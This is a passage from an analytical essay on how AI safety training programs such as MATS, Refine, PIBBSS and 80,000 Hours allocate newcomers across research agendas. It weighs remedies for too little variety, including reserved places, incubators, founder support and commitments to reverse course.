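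The timing suggests that MATS was correcting an imbalance. It announced its cut in 2024, more than a year before the DeepMind team published its change of direction, and the share had roughly halved by the start of 2025. MATS could make the cut without knowing that the agenda would disappoint, because it only had to notice that mechanistic interpretability was taking nearly half the places and that the next fellow would probably add more in another area. This is a useful example for other programs, because counting their own places is much easier than predicting which methods will fail.

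But the shift in places looks more like replacement than correction. Oversight and control rose from 17% to 31% in a year, then fell back to 18% as evaluations and interpretability grew. The favorite changed twice, while the combined share of the three areas stayed above 70%. People who think experiments on current models are the best way to reduce risk will see a healthy program adjusting its priorities, while those who agree with Ngo will think the program kept making the same bet.

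Both could be right about the numbers, since the disagreement is about how different the agendas are. If all three depend on the assumption that studying today's models will prepare people for much more capable ones, moving fellows among them offers little protection if that assumption is wrong. Agent foundations depends on the assumption much less, which is a reason to keep some of that work even if most experts expect it to fail.

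Agent foundations may also be harder to rebuild than interpretability, which could shrink by half and still have dozens of people able to train newcomers if opinion changed again. With two mentors taking perhaps three fellows each, agent foundations would train six people per cohort. If one mentor left, that number would fall to three, and a later adviser panel that wanted more agent foundations might find no other mentors to accept.

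## Ways to keep the intake varied, and what they cost

A program that keeps two or three mentors in agent foundations as insurance gives them fellows who could have worked on something most experts consider more promising. This wastes the fellows' effort if one agenda is clearly the best, or if AGI is so close that only one agenda can produce anything useful in time. The case for a varied intake depends on how likely the agenda experts favor is to fail, and on how much one more person adds to an agenda that already has plenty of researchers.

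### How much variety is worth paying for

Suppose that exactly one of two agendas, A and B, will turn out to work, and that the probability of its being A is p. Suppose also that a working agenda's output grows with the square root of the number of people on it, so four times as many people produce twice as much. If a share a of the field works on A, the expected output is proportional to:

p√a + (1 − p)√(1 − a)

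Output is highest when moving one more person from B to A would make no difference, which happens when:

a/(1 − a) = (p/(1 − p))²

If p is 0.7, A should get about 84% of the people and B about 16%. That produces about 9% more than putting everyone on A. Even a 50–50 split beats putting everyone on A, though only by 1%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that output grows with the square root of the number of people. If output grew in direct proportion to the number of people, each person would add more on A than on B however many people already worked on A, so everyone should work on A. If output grows with the number of people raised to the power b, the exponent 2 in the formula becomes 1/(1 − b). With b at 0.8, B's share falls from 16% to about 1.4%. So two people who agree that A has a 70% chance can still reach very different conclusions about variety if they assume different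 values of b.

Returns in AI safety probably diminish as more people join, because senior researchers can supervise only so many people. But a very small group, such as two people with no one to check their work, may achieve almost nothing. Dividing 16% of the field among ten long shots could therefore be worse than dividing it between two.

Short timelines matter mainly because they change p. If AGI is two years away and B needs five years, B has little chance of being the agenda that works in time. With p at 0.9, B's share falls to about 1%. Variety also helps less if both agendas could fail together.

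The formula gives the best mix for the whole field, which can differ a lot from the best mix for newcomers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 staff work on A and 100 on B, and 250 people are about to join. The formula gives B 194 of the 1,250 people, or 16% of the field, so B needs 94 of the newcomers. A selector who gave B 38% of the places would look biased toward an approach that is unlikely to succeed, although this would only bring B up to the share the formula recommends.

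No one has measured p or b for a real agenda, so selectors have to guess both. They can still compare the proposed remedies, which the table ranks by how strong the evidence is that they widen the range of work newcomers do.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved places | Fair: selectors can clearly move shares | Mentors whom experts rate lower |
| Recruiting from other fields | Weak: favorable ratings by mentors | Long transitions |
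| Support for founders | Weak: many new organizations, unclear variety | Scarce senior people, some harmful projects |
| Cause-neutral advice | Weak: career changes without a comparison group | Advisers' time |
| Incubators for new agendas | One small trial, which missed its target | Months of close attention |
| Teaching strategy | None on results, and low attendance | Research time |
| Tracks for generalists | None yet | Places and mentors |
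| Commitments to reverse | None: apparently untried | Reacting to noise |

### Reserved places for neglected agendas

The simplest remedy is to accept some mentors whom experts rate lower, so that more agendas have mentors. MATS does a version of this by accepting some mentors rated between 5 and 7 to broaden its research. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Kidd called such mentors "diversity picks" and said that MATS also looks for advisers who disagree with one another.

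Staff can clearly change what fellows work on. MATS halved interpretability's share in about a year, and it could use the same power to protect a small agenda. The published figures don't show whether the research improved as a result.

The cost seems modest. Reserving 5% of MATS's roughly 300 places a year would set aside about 15 fellowships, worth about $612,000 at MATS's own estimate of $40,800 each. If those fellows' work were 20% less useful than the work it displaced, the loss would equal the work of three fellows.

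Finding suitable mentors may be harder than finding the money. A commenter named Jeremy accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on what he considered the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that the accusation referred to two people, and that MATS had consulted experts in their field and past fellows' ratings. One of the two mentors seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee. MATS offered both mentors help with hiring, which may suit a researcher who wants an assistant better than a fellow would.

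Jeremy called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered, but he didn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse for its research priorities. His fair objection also applies to reserved places, because a committee that thinks little of an agenda shouldn't be the only judge of how many places to reserve for it.

A program would also have to define its reserved places carefully. MATS's "agency" track kept about an eighth of the program even as it lost most of its agent foundations mentors, so reserving places by track name would have protected very little.

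### Incubators for new agendas

Reserved places help only agendas that already have someone to lead them, while an incubator tries to produce new leaders. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran an incubator called Refine in 2022, hoping to create researchers with agendas radically different from the established ones. The company had argued that most of the variation in approaches comes from conceptual researchers, who are hard to find.

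According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, none of Refine's five participants met the program's own standard for success. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but not radically different ones, and a third was still developing an idea. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. All five said they would highly recommend the program.

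Refine's organizer, Adam Shimi, blamed the recruiting first. The program had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community interested in reasoning and AI risk), which would not attract a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also needed to improve on at least one trait that independent research requires, such as generating ideas or coping with the emotional and financial strain. And the program had spent too little time at the start on how alignment might work and why existing approaches might fail.

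Zero out of five is weak evidence against incubators in general. Even if each participant had a 20% chance of founding a radically new agenda, a remarkable rate, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. But Refine is the only one of these programs that published a count of new agendas, so its result deserves more attention than any satisfaction score.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That can work if there is plenty of time. Shimi already had a research plan and expected to do more good by working on it, so there was no second cohort.

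A later program, the *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, recruited mathematicians and physicists to spend six weeks with established mentors, mainly developing a research proposal, on a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, its organizers then replaced this pilot with a month-long course and a three-month mentored fellowship. Iliad scheduled more of both for autumn 2026. This should bring more mathematicians into the field, and the course covers agent foundations. But the new format looks much more like MATS than like Refine, and Iliad's announcements don't give a count of new agendas.

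AFFINE, a month-long retreat for 30 people in 2026, went further in the other direction by asking participants not to attempt anything they could make significant progress on in a month. They found this hard to believe at first and kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers think short programs push people into accepted ways of framing a problem, because nothing else reliably produces visible results in a few months. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the retreat at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organizers could not measure whether participants thought more freely, and didn't claim to.

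MATS plans to start a longer program, the Residency, in early 2027. It will take up to 30 residents a year for 6 to 24 months each, across three tracks, one of which accepts only people who are starting a new agenda or an organization to pursue one. The extra time addresses one obvious objection to Refine, but it also makes each failure more expensive, since MATS could probably train several fellows for the price of one two-year resident.

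### Support for founders

Kidd's post argued that AI safety gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organizations. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he runs an organization himself. By his figures, mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate the field would be about six times as large after eight years, and Kidd wanted it to grow 10 to 100 times as large.

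He asked 80,000 Hours to interview more founders and treat founding as a major career path. He also wanted funders to publish examples of organizations they would like to see. In a reply that supported his complaint about status, the head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, admitted to being more motivated to do original research than was good for the organization.

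Most of the objections were about who would respond to this encouragement. Nanda thought that founding was very hard and that people should usually get experience in the field first, because founders constantly make difficult judgments and often get no clear feedback on them. He considered most attempts to found mechanistic interpretability organizations doomed. Kidd pointed out that Nanda himself had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. That shows it can be right to support someone early, though Nanda became a mentor within an existing program, which is much less risky than running a new one.

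Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that founders of AI safety nonprofits need a good understanding of the problem themselves. An ordinary startup with a bad idea usually runs out of customers, but an AI safety nonprofit can survive for years by pleasing funders. Habryka expected that encouraging young founders would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to the big AI labs under a vague safety label. Kidd knew of only two companies of roughly this kind, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become profitable and that many more such companies would appear.

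More founders would not necessarily mean more variety. One commenter worried that incubators, pitches and calls for proposals lead people to start a fifth evaluations company, because everyone they ask already knows that evaluations are useful. If the whole field is overlooking a problem, asking people in the field for ideas is a poor way to find it. Kidd disagreed about the process because he had seen feedback on pitches reveal blind spots. He also thought another evaluations company would be welcome, since only three or four were of a decent size. That is a good reason to add capacity in evaluations, but it doesn't address the worry about variety.

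New organizations keep appearing. Catalyze Impact, an incubator, presented 11, including one that builds AI agents to automate safety research. About 10% of MATS alumni have become founders, although Kidd did little to encourage this beyond giving a short talk in each program and inviting interested fellows to see him. He expects most were already interested in founding, so it is unclear how much a larger effort would add.

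### Fast growth and the quality of newcomers

Several of these remedies bring in more people, which renews an old concern that the field could grow too fast. In 2023, critics said training programs were producing more researchers than the field could employ, helping the companies that build AI, and filling the field with people who repeat their mentors' opinions.

MATS answered each criticism. It said that three alumni had already started teams that hired others, and that alumni who went back to universities or industry might return later with better skills. Only 10% of fellows were undergraduates, and most of the others would have worked in AI anyway. A month into the main program, fellows also had to write a plan explaining which threat their project addressed and how it would help. Staff told them to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views.

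In weighing its help to AI companies, MATS estimated that one more typical fellow in safety would offset five to ten more typical researchers who make AI more capable. By that estimate, five alumni who went into that work would cancel out at most one who went into safety. The estimate was a guess, and it may not fit MATS alumni, because MATS selects people who are unlikely to be typical wherever they end up.

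A former MIRI recruiter replied to Kidd's post that the person whose mind they had most clearly changed left an unrelated job a few months later to help OpenAI make its models more capable. Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni do such work at the leading labs. Another 22% work on safety at companies. Some critics consider that work harmful, but Kidd thinks that on balance it is not.

Kidd's main answer to concerns about quality was that later stages can filter people out. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Habryka thought this missed the problem, because people who are turned away study what selectors reward and imitate it, which makes every signal less reliable as competition increases. The acceptance rate would be expected to fall in that case too, so its fall can't show that selection is working.

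The two also disagreed about the results. Habryka said the quality of the typical fellow had been falling for several cohorts, and that half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected that figure and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. They were measuring different things, and MATS may have become better at finding people who can run experiments but worse at finding people who think about strategy. Someone who had been in both an early and a recent cohort guessed that quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the early cohort.

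Kidd conceded that the share of fellows strongly inclined to create agendas seemed to have fallen, but said their number had generally grown. Both can happen when cohorts grow. A cohort of 30 that is 20% Connectors has six of them, and a cohort of 120 that is 10% Connectors has 12. The number probably matters more for a field whose employers expect to need more Connectors, provided that selectors and funders can still identify them in the larger group.

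The speed of a field's growth has a separate effect, because newcomers learn much of what they know from colleagues. If a field grows by 25% in a year, there are four experienced people for each newcomer. If it doubles, there is one. A commenter compared rapid growth to Eternal September, which began in 1993 when new users started joining internet discussion groups faster than existing users could teach them the customs. Slower growth helps preserve both good habits and stale opinions, so growing somewhat faster might make the field more varied.

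Kidd suggested tracking the alumni of several programs for years, including large remote ones such as SPAR, which had recently accepted about three times as many people as MATS. That would show whether less selective programs produce people who stay and do useful work, though it wouldn't settle what Habryka means by quality.

### Generalists and senior outsiders

Programs can also vary the intake by accepting different kinds of people. Kairos and Constellation, two nonprofits that run programs for newcomers, say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract only zero to five among hundreds of applicants. They also argue that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work in the field.

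The Generator Residency was designed to let 15 to 30 people spend the summer of 2026 running projects such as conferences and recruiting schemes. Its organizers hoped to place most of the job-seekers within a year of the program's end, so the main result isn't due until August 2027. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* describes a similar option for people in communications, advocacy and operations. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* describes a track whose first fellows were due to finish the main program on December 4, 2026.

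Generalists could make the field more flexible, because someone who can run a conference on interpretability can run one on control the following year. But they won't necessarily change which agendas get attention. In one MATS stream, for example, generalists will mainly search a database of thousands of people for candidates to match with an investment fund's companies and other priorities. This work is useful, but it serves priorities the fund has already chosen.

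Experienced researchers from other fields are more likely to bring new methods, and some could become the supervisors the field badly needs. MATS admitted in 2023 that only about 10% of its fellows were postdocs. It wanted more, but had relied on others in the community to reach senior people, and they didn't seem to be doing so. The Residency's Bridge track now offers professors and industry researchers time to build a record in AI safety. This is a sensible response to the difficulty of changing fields, since few professors will give up a job for a twelve-week fellowship.

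PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, has the longest record here. It became more confident that it could attract strong candidates, but said it needed to get better at reaching the more conceptual social sciences. Refine had run into the same difficulty. In PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship, six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher. But the mentors were rating people they had chosen to work with, and a good summer project is only a first step toward a new line of research that other people take up, which is what would justify the cost.

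### Teaching fellows to judge strategy

If fellows could judge for themselves which research matters, they would depend less on whatever their mentor was working on. An open letter in 2023 urged MATS to hold many more seminars on research strategy and the philosophy of science. Its author had looked through the previous cohort's seminars and found little on either, apart from a debate about how much to invest in interpretability.

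MATS replied that it had also run strategy workshops and given fellows individual support, and planned to do more. It wanted fellows to have broad knowledge, depth in one area, and careful reasoning about which problems to choose. But mentors had the final say on which projects to offer, so a fellow who came to doubt their project had limited power to change it.

By late 2025 MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, and Kidd said that attendance was low compared with attendance at its seminars. A commenter suspected that fellows couldn't spare the time because they were competing for extensions. Kidd doubted that the pressure was so great, since most fellows get an extension. Fellows may still feel pressure, because no one knows in advance who will miss out.

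MATS could make the workshops compulsory. At half a day a week, they would take a tenth of a fellow's working time, which would be worthwhile if they kept even a few people from spending years on the wrong problem. There is no evidence yet that they would. Even if the workshops improved fellows' judgment, they might not increase variety. According to the letter, with limited people and time, the field needed only five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, and should put most of its effort into existing ones.

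### Independent advisers and promises to reverse

Career advice can preserve variety between causes if some advisers don't favor any one cause. The main example is Probably Good. Over about a year and a half, it helped more than 85 people move into careers it considers valuable, and more than 190 change their plans. It describes the first figure as 17 times the previous one, which implies an earlier total of only about five.

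Like the totals from 80,000 Hours, these totals don't account for what would have happened anyway. The growth followed a large grant from Coefficient Giving, so the main alternative to 80,000 Hours depends partly on the same donor. An adviser who is neutral between AI and animal welfare may also know little about the choice between control and agent foundations. Someone would have to set up a different service to give independent advice on that choice.

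Advisers who favor one cause could commit in advance to reversing course under stated conditions. After 80,000 Hours announced its refocus, a reader suggested that it promise to return to its broader work if, for example, investment in AI fell below a certain amount per year or models failed to reach a certain benchmark by 2030. The reader thought this would reassure people working on other causes that the change could be undone.

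80,000 Hours planned to revisit its goals after 2025 and said it might change its mind in response to news about where AI was heading or how much good its own strategy was doing. The reader's conditions cover only the news about AI. AI could advance exactly as expected while the advice achieved little, so a complete promise would also need a measure of the organization's counterfactual effect, which 80,000 Hours doesn't have.

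Even conditions about AI are hard to write well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video on why so many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already swinging back. If 80,000 Hours had promised to reverse its refocus once Lifland's median forecast reached 2035, it would have had to do so in November 2025, and by April the forecast was back to about mid-2033. Requiring the forecast to stay at 2035 or later for a full year would have avoided that mistake. But when a change is real, waiting means another year of hiring and publishing for the wrong strategy.

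An organization could name judges for conditions that can't be reduced to a number. Habryka offered Kidd a bet that would be settled this way. A small panel they both trusted would decide after five years how well a list of recently founded organizations had turned out. 80,000 Hours could give a similar panel its internal data each year, ask whether the case for the refocus still held, and publish the answer. This would take a few days of several busy people's time, and the hardest part would be finding judges who know AI well and don't already work on it.
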